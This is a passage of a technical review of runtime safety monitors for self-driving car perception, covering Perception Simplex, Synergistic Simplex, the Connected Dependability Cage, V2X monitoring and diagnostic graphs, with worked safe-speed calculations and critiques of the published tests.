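The safety layer can be this simple because it does not need to know what an obstacle is. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, give a short mathematical argument for this. They call a trip successful if the car reaches its destination and, at every moment before that, is outside every obstacle. If the obstacles occupy the areas O₁, O₂ and so on up to O_M, then

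outside O₁ and outside O₂ and … and outside O_M = outside (O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M)

The right-hand side contains only the combined area of all the obstacles. Knowing which ground is occupied is therefore enough to avoid every collision, even if the car cannot separate adjacent obstacles or classify them.

Bansal and colleagues discard other details in the same way. An obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath. The detector may underestimate an obstacle's distance, as in the Intel monitor, but must not overestimate it by more than a fixed tolerance. They also argue that an obstacle completely hidden behind another does not need to be detected, because a car that avoids the nearer one will not reach the farther one.

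The argument about classes is sound for stationary obstacles. For moving obstacles, the formula assumes that the areas they will occupy are known. The car has to predict those areas, and knowing the class helps a great deal, since a pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road and a lamp post will not. Perception Simplex avoids the problem by allowing for the hardest possible acceleration when it assesses collision risk, and by limiting its guarantee to stationary obstacles. The argument about hidden obstacles is weaker, for the same reason as in the Intel test: a pedestrian can step out from behind the nearer obstacle.

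### Which obstacles the laser always finds

Like the Intel monitor, Depth Clustering moves up each column of laser points and measures the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road, this slope stays near zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, the algorithm marks the point and all points above it in the column as part of an obstacle. The new contribution is a proof of the conditions under which such a rule must succeed.

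Suppose two neighbouring beams hit the upright back of a stopped car. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the car has some slope α. The next line, between the two points on the car, is vertical, so its slope is 90 degrees. The slope changes by α at the first step and by 90° − α at the next. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more. That is far above the threshold of 10 degrees, so the algorithm cannot classify the car as road.

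If only one beam hits the obstacle, α alone must exceed 10 degrees, and it might not for a low object such as a plank.

To be certain of detection, an obstacle must be tall enough for two beams to hit it, or for one beam to hit it at a steep enough slope. Because the beams fan out, the gap between neighbours widens in proportion to the distance, and the required height grows with it. The exact minimum jumps up and down as individual beams pass over the obstacle's top edge, so the researchers draw a straight line that lies on or above every jump. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

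y ≥ a·x + b

The constants a and b depend on the beam angles, the sensor height and the slope threshold. The researchers call this condition the detectability model. They also derive versions for leaning surfaces, hills, measurement noise, and objects raised above the road, such as a car body with 27 cm of ground clearance. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the model to air taxis, with a stricter condition that always requires two consecutive returns from the obstacle.

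The model has three preconditions. Every beam that hits something solid must produce a measurable return, which rules out thick fog, smoke, and surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. The obstacle must be too wide to fit between neighbouring columns of points, which means 17 cm at 75 m for the LiDAR used to record the Waymo Open Dataset. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle. For the same LiDAR, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, where the researchers suggest adding sensors lower on the car.

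### From detection range to maximum speed

The detectability model gives a distance, and the braking formula turns that distance into a speed. The calculation starts with the smallest obstacle height, y, that the car must always avoid, which the researchers expect a regulator to set. Rearranging the model gives the greatest distance at which detection is certain:

x = (y − b) / a

If the LiDAR's own range is shorter than this, for example in haze, the shorter figure applies. Subtracting a safety margin leaves the distance D in which the car has to stop. During the delay L between sensing and braking, a car at speed v travels v·L metres. Braking at a deceleration r then takes another v²/(2r) metres. At the maximum safe speed, the two together use up exactly the available distance:

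v·L + v²/(2r) = D

Solving for v gives

v_max = √((r·L)² + 2·r·D) − r·L

With the invented values a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, the required height is 10 cm plus 1 cm for every metre of distance. An obstacle 0.5 m tall is then certain to be detected within 40 m. With a margin of 1 m, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the maximum speed is 18.3 m/s (66 km/h). On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², it drops to 14.4 m/s, slightly below the car's speed of 15 m/s in the cyclist example. If the regulator also wanted the car to avoid objects 0.2 m tall, detection would be certain only within 10 m, and the maximum speed even on a dry road would be 8.1 m/s (29 km/h).

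The simulation assumed braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds, a margin of 0.1 m and an obstacle 0.75 m tall, representing the back of a saloon car. These values gave a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). This implies that detection was guaranteed only within about 21 m, although the simulated LiDAR had a range of 100 m. Its 32 beams were spread over about 40 degrees, so the gaps between them widened quickly with distance. The Waymo LiDAR has 64 beams over half that angle, and the exact minimum height stayed below 0.5 m up to its limit of 75 m.

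The delay of 0.01 seconds is too optimistic. It roughly matches the longest time the decision logic took in the researchers' measurements, 9.8 milliseconds, but Depth Clustering needed up to 38 milliseconds before that. Neither figure includes waiting for the next laser sweep or for the brakes to respond. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the maximum speed falls from 17.7 to 15.7 m/s. The formula still works, but its guarantee depends on engineers entering accurate values.

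### Tests on recorded drives and with Apollo

Bansal and colleagues tested Depth Clustering on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from the 202 in the Waymo validation set. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each obstacle once per frame. The researchers removed obstacles closer than 6.7 m and those the car could not have hit before stopping, which left 7,565.

A detection counted if it overstated the distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5% and covered at least 75% of the obstacle's width as seen from the car. By this automatic count, the algorithm missed 163 obstacles, or 2.2%. The researchers then inspected each of these by eye. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or out of place. The other ten were consecutive frames of one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. The researchers accepted these as detections too, which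 left no misses.

This is good evidence, with some reservations. The researchers judged their own algorithm's failures and did not re-examine its 7,402 successes in the same way. They also did not report how often the algorithm found obstacles that were not there, and the scenes contained no bad weather. The test does partly fill a gap in the proof, which covers only the separation of obstacles from road. Depth Clustering then groups the points and filters out noise, and a filter that discards a small group of points could remove a real obstacle. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which caused no harm in these 16 scenes.

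The researchers connected Apollo to the LGSVL driving simulator and placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path. The car started 10 to 100 m away at 5 to 40 m/s. Each combination of distance and speed ran ten times in each of three configurations, totaling 2,400 runs. In the first, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which shows the best that braking can achieve. In the third, the main test, the researchers deleted the obstacle from Apollo's output so that only the safety layer could respond to it.

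At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer produced the same results in the main test as full braking from the start, as the theory predicts. Even full braking cannot prevent some collisions. For example, a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 15 m to stop, so it will hit a vehicle that is 10 m away when the run begins.

Above the limit, the safety layer did worse than ideal braking, though it still prevented some collisions. In some runs the beams happened to hit the obstacle beyond the guaranteed range. In others the safety layer happened to brake early because of a ghost. On an empty road, the same ghosts would cause unnecessary braking. The researchers examined unnecessary braking in only one situation, with the car starting at 1 m/s and an obstacle 50 m ahead in the next lane. Perception Simplex braked a little more than Apollo alone, with little effect on speed.

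### Sending constraints back to the planner

In a later experiment, with an obstacle close to the car's lane, Perception Simplex hindered driving much more, and the car completed only one run in ten. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace the problem to two features of the earlier design. It has no lane information, so it may brake for an obstacle that the car would pass safely, and its only response is to stop. Their design keeps the safety layer but adds a link in each direction between it and the mission layer.

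The link to the mission layer lets the planner correct its mistake. If the proposed action would violate a safety constraint, the safety layer sends that constraint back to the planner, for example the position of a missed obstacle. The planner then proposes a new action, such as changing lanes. If the new action satisfies the constraint, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the car brakes.

A theorem shows that this procedure always ends in a safe action. The car can only carry out the original plan, the revised plan or the braking manoeuvre. It carries out either plan only after the safety layer has verified it, and braking is safe by assumption. The proof therefore holds only if the safety layer never accepts an unsafe plan and the car starts in a state from which it can stop safely.

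The proof treats the decision as instantaneous, but replanning takes time. If the planner needs 0.1 seconds, a car at 15 m/s travels another 1.5 m before it begins to brake. Engineers would have to include that time in the delay L and lower the maximum speed accordingly.

### Which learned outputs the safety layer may use

The link in the other direction is more controversial because it lets the safety layer use outputs from neural networks. Engineers normally forbid this, since an error in a network could disable the check that should catch it. The Intel monitor uses learned scores but overrides them with geometry for clear obstacles. Bansal and colleagues instead consider where in the software an output comes from.

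They draw the software as a graph in which an arrow runs from one function to another if a fault in the first can cause a fault in the second. They assume the graph has no loops and every path ends in a single planning or control function. A learned function can then relate to the mission layer's obstacle detector in one of three ways.

Upstream functions feed the obstacle detector, but the theorems require that the safety layer not use them. Suppose a learned preprocessing step mistakes a cyclist's LiDAR points for noise and removes them. The mission layer's detector misses her, but Perception Simplex still finds her because its safety layer uses the original LiDAR data. If the safety layer also used the preprocessed data, the same fault would make both layers miss her.

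Downstream functions use the obstacle detector's results. Feeding their output into the safety layer could create a loop from one cycle to the next, which the graph cannot represent. The researchers exclude these functions and leave their analysis to future work.

The theorems allow the safety layer to use **independent functions**, which neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. The researchers give lane detection as an example. If the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector works, the safety layer receives correct lane information and still catches the missed obstacle. If the lane detector fails, the car may drift into oncoming traffic, but Perception Simplex does not guarantee against that either. The guarantee therefore covers the same case in both designs, a failure of the obstacle detector alone.

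The designs differ when both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action through the planner, f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. Given that both detectors have failed, the probability of an unsafe action is

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁·f₂ without a safety layer
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
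- f₁ + f₂·f₃ − f₁·f₂·f₃ with Synergistic Simplex

With the invented values f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, these come to 55%, 10% and 28%. Synergistic Simplex is safer than no monitor but less safe than Perception Simplex. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this and say they deliberately traded a little robustness for better performance. The amount of robustness lost depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which the researchers did not measure.

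### Experiments with both links

In the resulting design, the car brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, as in Perception Simplex. If the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, the car only releases the throttle. It ignores obstacles farther to the side.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with a single stationary obstacle, no other traffic, and clear daylight. The mission layer was TransFuser++, a network that turns camera and LiDAR data directly into a driving path. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. They ran each system ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own.

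| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in lane | Runs with a collision, obstacle in nearby lane | Routes completed, obstacle in nearby lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

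The in-lane test confirms that either safety layer prevents the collision. Neither car completed the route because the researchers ended every run once emergency braking had stopped the car.

In the nearby-lane test, adding lane information raised completed routes from one in ten to seven in ten. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but all the runs used variations of one simple scene, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. In the failed runs with lane information, the lane detector had placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. The unprotected car did best in this test because the missed obstacle was never in its way.

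TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so the researchers tested the link to the planner separately in nuPlan, another simulator, again with a missed obstacle in the car's lane. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, or 74%. In these runs, the planner changed lanes before the car reached the point where the safety layer would have braked. The paper gives no nuPlan results for Perception Simplex, so it is unclear how many of the 29 successes were due to the link. They are not comparable with the zero completed routes in CARLA, because both the planner and the simulator were different. No experiment has combined the two links in one car.

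### Moving obstacles and blinded sensors

Both designs guarantee safety only for stationary obstacles. A car that obeys the safe-speed formula can still hit an obstacle moving towards it. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 15 m/s, below the paper's limit, and a saloon car 21 m ahead is reversing towards it at 5 m/s. The automated car needs about 2 seconds to stop at 7.5 m/s², but the two collide after about 1.5 seconds, while the automated car is still moving at 4 m/s. The safety layer's braking would make the impact milder but would not prevent it.

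Bansal and colleagues argue that obstacles moving away only give the car more room, so the guarantee applies on highways with separate carriageways. With the simulated LiDAR, the guarantee's limit of 64 km/h would be too slow for most highways. The denser Waymo LiDAR would raise the limit to about 113 km/h, given certain detection at 75 m, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds. However, a lorry that changes lanes just in front of the car is also moving away, and it can enter the car's path well inside the stopping distance. Lane information may make this case worse, because the car only releases the throttle until the lorry crosses the line, whereas Perception Simplex might already have braked.

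The visible width of the cyclist half hidden by the van might be a problem, but her motion is not, because she is also moving away. At 21 m, an obstacle must be at least 37 cm wide for the simulated LiDAR to be certain to hit it, and the visible half of a cyclist may be narrower than that. The minimum for the Waymo LiDAR at that distance is only 5 cm, so whether the guarantee covers her can depend on the sensor.

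The assumption of working sensors is harder to defend, because weather affects LiDAR without breaking it. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. Haze would therefore reduce a range of 100 m to 10 m, which allows a speed of 12 m/s with the paper's other values. Dense fog would reduce it to 1 m, too short for any beam from the roof to reach the road, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The car would have to measure visibility continuously to set the right limit, a task the paper leaves to other work. Dirt on the LiDAR could also cause a common-cause failure, since the mission layer also used LiDAR in both sets of experiments.

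### One network, two outputs

Synergistic Simplex's guarantee also depends on correct lane detection, and in the experiments the same network supplied both the lane information and the object list. Networks like TransFuser++ typically process the sensor data in a large shared part and then branch into separate outputs. If glare or an unfamiliar road surface causes errors in the shared part, the network may miss a cyclist and misplace the lane line at the same time, so the two outputs may not fail independently.

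Bansal and colleagues reply that they are, under the definition in their theorem, because neither output feeds into the other. They add that the car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as earlier Simplex designs needed working brakes. Neither design's guarantee covers a lane detection fault, so in their view the new link does not create a new kind of failure.

The reply is correct about the theorem but does not settle the practical question. The definition only requires that no arrow leads from one function to the other, so two functions with a common source still count as independent. Yet a fault in that source can reach the safety layer through the lane output, much as it would through the upstream link that the theorems exclude. The comparison with brakes is also weak, because a brake failure is not obviously connected to a missed obstacle, whereas glare can cause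 a missed obstacle and a lane error at the same time. If the lane error places the cyclist in the neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex would still brake for her, but the newer design would only release the throttle.

The CARLA tests could not reveal this problem. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying commands from an empty road, which did not disturb the lane-detection network, and the researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout. A lane detector with its own camera and training data would make a joint failure less likely, though glare from a low sun could still affect both cameras.

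## The Connected Dependability Cage

The Intel monitor and both Simplex designs compare a detector's object list with obstacles that geometric rules find in LiDAR data. Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology instead compare several neural networks with one another. They use geometric detection as a backup and add a human operator for problems the car cannot resolve. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of this design.

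The cage began in 2018 as a pair of monitors for the whole vehicle. One checked whether the vehicle was behaving correctly, and the other whether its developers had tested the kind of situation it was in. Later prototypes contained only the first monitor. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a delivery vehicle that stops when its LiDAR detects an obstacle in the area it needs for braking, or when its camera image loses sharpness.

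The 2026 version applies both checks to perception alone. A Function Monitor checks for contradictions between the neural networks, and an Anomaly Monitor checks for scenes unlike the networks' training data. An alarm from either one also makes the car record its sensor data, so that engineers can retrain the networks on the scene.

### Comparing object lists inside the Safe Zone

The primary channel contains several networks that use different sensors, and each produces its own object list. The Function Monitor compares these lists only within the Safe Zone, an area that the software calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Outside this zone, the lists would constantly differ on objects that hardly matter, partly because a LiDAR usually has a longer range and a wider field of view than a camera.

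Suppose the Safe Zone were 27 m long, the car's stopping distance from 15 m/s in the cyclist example. A disagreement about the cyclist 43 m ahead would raise an alarm only once she was 27 m away. That would still be early enough, since the car would need to brake at only about 2 m/s². The zone works less well for oncoming traffic because its size depends only on the car's own motion. A vehicle approaching at 15 m/s would enter the zone less than a second before a collision, and the car needs three seconds to brake to a stop.

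*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes how to match a camera's object list with a LiDAR's. The software first removes every object outside the Safe Zone. If both lists are then empty, it reports that they agree. Otherwise it compares each LiDAR object with each camera object by class, distance, width and height. Two objects match if all the differences are below thresholds that engineers set in a hazard analysis. If any object has no match, the lists are inconsistent.

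The two sensors deliver data at different rates, so the software allows time to match each object. In the published pseudocode, an unmatched object triggers the alarm only when this timeout runs out. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, for example, a car at 15 m/s would travel another 4.5 m before the alarm.

The procedure can also fail to flag a missed object. It does not compare objects' sideways positions, and it allows one camera object to match several LiDAR objects. If the LiDAR network lists two pedestrians of similar size side by side and the camera network lists only one of them, all three entries are matched and the monitor reports no inconsistency. If both networks miss the half-hidden cyclist, both lists are empty and the monitor treats them as consistent.

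### Voting between models

To resolve disagreements between the lists, a voter drops any model that deviates too far from the others before the software fuses the remaining lists into one. An object inside the Safe Zone can enter the fused list only if a majority of the models confirm it.

Suppose three models are running. If two of them list the cyclist and the third does not, the voter drops the third model and the car brakes for her as usual. With only two models, one lists her and the other does not, and there is no majority. Perhaps one network has missed a real cyclist, or perhaps the other has invented one. The disagreement looks the same in both cases, so the only safe response is to stop. (Further tests on the individual modules can narrow down the fault, which is the idea behind diagnostic graphs.)

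A third model lets the car keep driving, but it introduces a danger that the paper does not discuss. If both camera networks miss the half-hidden cyclist and only the LiDAR network detects her, the voter follows the published rule and drops the one model that is right. The car then drives on with a fused list that omits her, whereas the two-model version would have stopped. Intel's fusion rule avoids this problem by letting clear geometric evidence of an obstacle override both of its networks.

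A voter could instead accept any object that at least one model lists. That protects against misses but lets every ghost through. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much any voting rule can achieve. They ran several detectors on 2,000 images from the CARLA simulator and calculated two limits. The upper limit counts a real or reported object as correct if at least one model is right about it:

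upper limit = 1 − average over all images of (errors common to all models ÷ all real or reported objects)

The lower limit uses the errors that at least one model made instead of the errors common to all of them. Every voting rule must fall between the two limits, because it cannot correct an error that all models share and would not discard a result that they all get right.

| Models, all using the same camera image | Lower limit | Upper limit |
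|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 95.6% |

Two models were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. At least one model was wrong in 27.5% of cases and both were wrong in 9.6%, so each was wrong in about 18.6% on average. Independent errors would have coincided in only about 3.4% of cases. The overlap also depended on which models were paired. Pairs from the YOLO family of detectors shared errors in about 15% of cases, compared with 7% for the best pair, which combined two different designs. A camera network and a LiDAR network might share fewer errors still, but the experiment used only cameras.

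Actual voting fell well short of the upper limit. A majority vote of the first three models had a mean average precision, a standard detector score from 0 to 1, of 0.560. Accepting every object that any of them listed raised the score to 0.584, but the best of the three scored 0.588 alone. Four models did slightly better, scoring 0.609 when two votes were enough to accept an object. These results show that adding models and counting votes does not guarantee a better list, though mean average precision, like other standard detector scores, is a poor measure of danger.

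### Unfamiliar scenes and the rule-based fallback

Voting cannot help when a scene contains something that none of the networks has learned, so the Anomaly Monitor examines the camera image itself. Aslam and colleagues name two methods for this, an autoencoder and GANomaly. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on familiar scenes, it rebuilds those well, so a poor reconstruction suggests something new. GANomaly also encodes the rebuilt image and compares the two codes. Members of the Clausthal group set out to apply it to real street scenes in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023).

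When this monitor raises an alarm, a switch replaces the networks' output with that of a rule-based LiDAR detector. As in Simplex, a simpler component takes over from a complex one. The detector groups laser points that lie close together and fits shapes of fixed size to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It needs no training data, so gaps in the networks' training data cannot affect it. After the switch, the car can continue under restrictions or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

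The switch could also make perception worse. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie, which the monitor should flag because the training data contained no such behaviour. The networks may still have recognised the cyclist correctly, and the car would then replace a good object list with a cruder one. Size rules can also miss a person lying on the road, who fits neither a car-sized rectangle nor an upright cylinder and is low enough that a filter could classify them as road surface. Aniculaesei and colleagues report that the height filter in their delivery vehicle did not always separate relevant points from the ground.

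### From the vehicle to a remote operator

The operator sits in a control centre and can supervise several vehicles using live camera and LiDAR data. The table lists the steps in handling a problem, from the first disagreement until the car drives itself again. The first two steps come from the 2026 design. The driving modes come from the earlier versions, which the researchers have not yet fully combined with the 2026 design.

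| Situation | Response | Who is responsible for driving |
|---|---|---|
| One model disagrees with the majority | The voter drops it and the car drives on | Vehicle |
| The scene is unlike the training data | The switch selects rule-based detection | Vehicle |
| The car cannot continue safely | Emergency stop | Operator |
| The operator permits limited driving | Lower speed and a smaller Safe Zone | Vehicle and operator together |
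| The operator, or a driver in the car, takes the controls | Manual driving | That person |
| The operator confirms that the problem is over | Fully autonomous driving resumes | Vehicle |

The emergency stop is the only driving mode the vehicle can enter on its own. Every other mode change needs a human decision, including the release of the brakes. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) implements these rules as a state machine, a model that lists every mode and every permitted change between modes. A qualified code generator turned the model into software, which makes it easier to verify that no other change can occur.

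This makes it clear who is responsible, but the operator becomes responsible as soon as the emergency stop begins, before having had time to look at the images. This matters little in a parking lot, but on a highway an emergency stop can itself be dangerous, and although the operator can get the car moving again, they cannot prevent the danger in the first few seconds.

The arrangement also depends on a fast data connection with little delay. Aniculaesei and colleagues assume that one exists and point to a test network along 280 km of roads in Lower Saxony. Human supervision will probably remain part of such systems in Germany, because a 2021 law requires a technical supervisor who can stop a driverless vehicle or authorise its manoeuvres. But an operator's attention is limited. If low sun or sudden snow caused perception errors in twenty cars at once, all twenty might stop and wait for the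 same few operators.

### Tests with a model car and a delivery vehicle

The 2024 study tested the list comparison on a stationary model car, one eighth of full size, in three scenes:

- A wooden figure stood outside the Safe Zone, where only the LiDAR network detected it. The monitor reported agreement.
- The figure stood inside the zone, again visible only to the LiDAR network. The monitor reported a contradiction.
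- A traffic light stood inside the zone, and both networks detected it. The monitor reported agreement.

All three results were correct, which confirms that the software follows its rules, but the researchers arranged each scene to produce a particular answer. The two channels were also less independent than their names suggest, because both networks were versions of YOLO Nano and the distances came from the point cloud of a single LiDAR camera.

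Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the older, whole-vehicle cage with real braking on their full-size electric delivery vehicle, PLUTO. They drove it towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the Safe Zone and the LiDAR settings until it stopped at least 1 m short every time and completed several laps without unnecessary stops.

*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) reports a demonstration of the remote layer at an enclosed site in Hamburg in 2022. A parked car narrowed PLUTO's route, and the cage stopped the vehicle 1 m from the car. The operator looked at the scene and permitted limited driving, and PLUTO passed slowly through the gap.

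This is a good use of a human, who could see that the gap was wide enough. In the newer design, however, shrinking the Safe Zone to get past a parked car would also shrink the area in which the Function Monitor can detect a missed pedestrian, because the monitor compares lists only inside that zone.

### A poster and a person on the road

For the 2026 paper, the researchers fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a rooftop sensor box and drove it in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. One network used a camera and the other used LiDAR.

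The Function Monitor was tested with a box on the road that had a picture of a car attached to it. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the LiDAR network assigned no vehicle class to the few points it received from the box. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor detected the contradiction and triggered an emergency stop.

Stopping was the right response because a real box blocked the way, but the alarm depended on the picture on it. If the box had been plain, the camera network might also have listed nothing, and two empty lists count as agreement. The older cage would probably have stopped for a plain box because it reacted to laser points in the Safe Zone whether or not a network recognised them. The new design still has a geometric detector that could find such a box, but the car uses it only after the Anomaly Monitor raises an alarm.

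In the test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The networks' training data included pedestrians but none in this position. The monitor flagged the scene, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the data. The researchers retrained the perception model with the recording and repeated the test. This time the model recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm.

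The evaluation consists of these two scenarios, although the researchers describe "extensive vehicle testing" in the abstract. It was purely qualitative, with no rates of missed errors or false alarms. The researchers tested each monitor alone, so the results do not show what happens when both raise an alarm or when they disagree. They also state that they did not validate the switch to rule-based detection. They could not test a majority vote because they had only two models. The car demonstrated only an emergency stop, although the design's main purpose is to let a car continue safely after a perception failure.

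### When retraining silences the alarm

In the second run, a person lay in the same parking lot, after the model had trained on a recording of that scene. The result shows that the model can learn a scene it has been given. Aslam and colleagues present it as evidence that the system improves with experience. That is a reasonable hope, since a car that stops for every unusual posture would be hard to use, but a fair test would use different people, clothes, lighting and streets.

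The missing alarm is even harder to interpret. The Anomaly Monitor measures whether a scene is familiar, and retraining makes it familiar by design, but this does not show that the detector now finds lying people reliably. If the monitor generalises from the recording more readily than the detector does, it could classify a person lying on a dark street as familiar while the detector still misses them. The car could then drive on without warning, whereas before retraining it would have made an emergency stop.

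Engineers could reduce this risk by keeping the alarm for lying people active until the detector passes a test on new recordings of them. They would also need to check that the car still brakes. In the first run the alarm stopped the car, but in the second the planner had to respond to the pedestrian on the object list, and the researchers do not report how the car reacted.

### Checking perception against other vehicles

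All the monitors in the cage rely on sensors on the same car. The van that hides half of the cyclist from the camera may also hide her from the LiDAR, but a roadside camera across the street might have a full view of her. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, by Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, proposes using such outside views as a check. The concept uses V2X (vehicle-to-everything) communication, which lets vehicles, roadside sensors and pedestrians' phones exchange data by radio.

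Each participant broadcasts the objects it has detected and its confidence in each. Vehicles and roadside units with overlapping views may all report the same cyclist, and her phone may add its own location. Software matches these reports and fuses them into a common model of the road, then compares each vehicle's object list with that model. If the model includes a cyclist who is missing from a vehicle's list, that counts as a miss, and the vehicle can switch to a fallback system.

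Delay is the main difficulty. The participants measure and transmit at different times, so the software must predict where each object is now. If a report is 0.3 seconds old, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s has moved 1.5 m, and a car at 15 m/s has moved 4.5 m. A poor prediction can make one object look like two, which causes a false alarm, or lead the software to match a report to the wrong object, which hides a missed detection. Castelino and colleagues consider ignoring reports that arrive too late, but note that this could discard the only report that matters.

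Running the check on a roadside computer keeps it independent of the car's hardware, but that computer receives only what the car transmits, and the connection adds delay. A computer in the car has access to more data but must process potentially many messages without slowing down the perception system it is checking.

The common model also depends on the accuracy of the reports. Several cars from one manufacturer may run the same network and miss the same cyclist, and they could outvote a roadside camera that detects her. On a road without roadside sensors or other connected vehicles, a car has no other reports to compare with its own. Aslam and colleagues therefore regard V2X as a useful extra layer when available, but not as a replacement for onboard monitors. Castelino and colleagues had not yet tested their concept and proposed a first trial in simulation, with objects deleted to imitate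 missed detections.

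## Diagnostic graphs for a whole perception stack

When the two networks in the Connected Dependability Cage disagree about an object, the car has to stop, because a single comparison cannot show which network is wrong. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method that combines many comparisons to find out. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) divide the problem into fault detection, which means deciding whether anything in the perception stack is wrong, and fault identification, which means deciding which module or output is wrong.

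Identification is harder, but it gives the car more options than slowing down or stopping. If the monitor finds that the camera's list of objects is missing a cyclist whom the radar detected, the car can use the radar's position for her. Engineers could also use the result to decide which module to improve, and regulators to trace the cause of an accident. The researchers use "fault" broadly, to include a wrong answer from a neural network that runs as built.

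### What a test result implies

A diagnostic graph links possible faults to tests. A fault might be that the camera's object list is missing an object, and a test might compare that list with the LiDAR's. A line connects each test to every fault that could make it fail. The graph also contains known relationships, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

The method treats every module as a black box, so almost any existing monitor can serve as a test. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives examples from software that estimates the car's position. Checking a GPS reading against a map can reveal that the reading places the car in water. A module that estimates the car's movement from successive camera images can report that the images are too dark.

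What a result implies depends on how reliable the test is. The 2022 paper defines three levels:

- An **OR** test fails if there is at least one fault among those it checks, and passes otherwise.
- A **Weak-OR** test works the same way, except that it may pass when everything it checks is faulty. This happens when two detectors miss the same cyclist.
- A **Weaker-OR** test always passes when there is no fault, but may pass or fail when there is one. A failed test therefore proves that something is wrong, while a passed test proves nothing.

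### A camera, a LiDAR and a fusion module

Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each produce an object list, and a fusion module combines the lists. For simplicity, each module and its list count as one component. If the only test compares the two detectors' lists and it fails, either detector could be at fault.

A further test compares the camera's list with the fused list. If both tests are of the Weak-OR type, these are the possible explanations for each pattern of results:

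| Camera–LiDAR test | Camera–fusion test | Explanation with at most one fault | Explanations with two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Camera | Any two of the three components |
| Fails | Passes | LiDAR | Camera and fusion |
| Passes | Fails | Fusion | Camera and LiDAR |
| Passes | Passes | No fault | None |

If at most one component is faulty, each pattern has exactly one explanation. If two may be faulty, the pattern in the second row has two explanations that call for opposite responses. Either the LiDAR detector has listed a cyclist who does not exist, or the camera detector has missed a real cyclist and the fusion module has dropped the LiDAR detection.

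The diagnosability of a graph (κ) is the largest number of simultaneous faults that the tests can always identify. In this example, κ is 0 with one test, and adding the camera–fusion test raises it to 1. A third test, between the LiDAR and the fused list, would leave it at 1. For Weak-OR tests that each compare two components, identifying κ faults requires at least 2κ + 1 components, so that the healthy ones form a majority, and each component must take part in at least κ tests. These conditions come from research in the 1960s and 1970s on computers whose processors test one another.

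Comparisons over time add components and tests. If the software keeps the lists from two successive moments, it has six lists and can also compare each list with its predecessor. This raises κ to 2. However, a camera detector that misses the cyclist at both moments counts as two faults, so a κ of 2 covers only one component with a lasting fault.

The same limit applies to the example in the 2020 paper, where κ rises from 1 to 3 when three modules that report 100 times a second are compared over 0.02 seconds. Each module reports three times in that period, so one module that stays faulty throughout accounts for all three faults that κ allows.

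### The smallest explanation and the likeliest one

The deterministic algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that could have produced the test results. In the version for Weaker-OR tests, it solves this problem:

minimise the number of faults, so that

- every failed test has at least one fault among those it checks, and
- every module with a faulty output is itself faulty.

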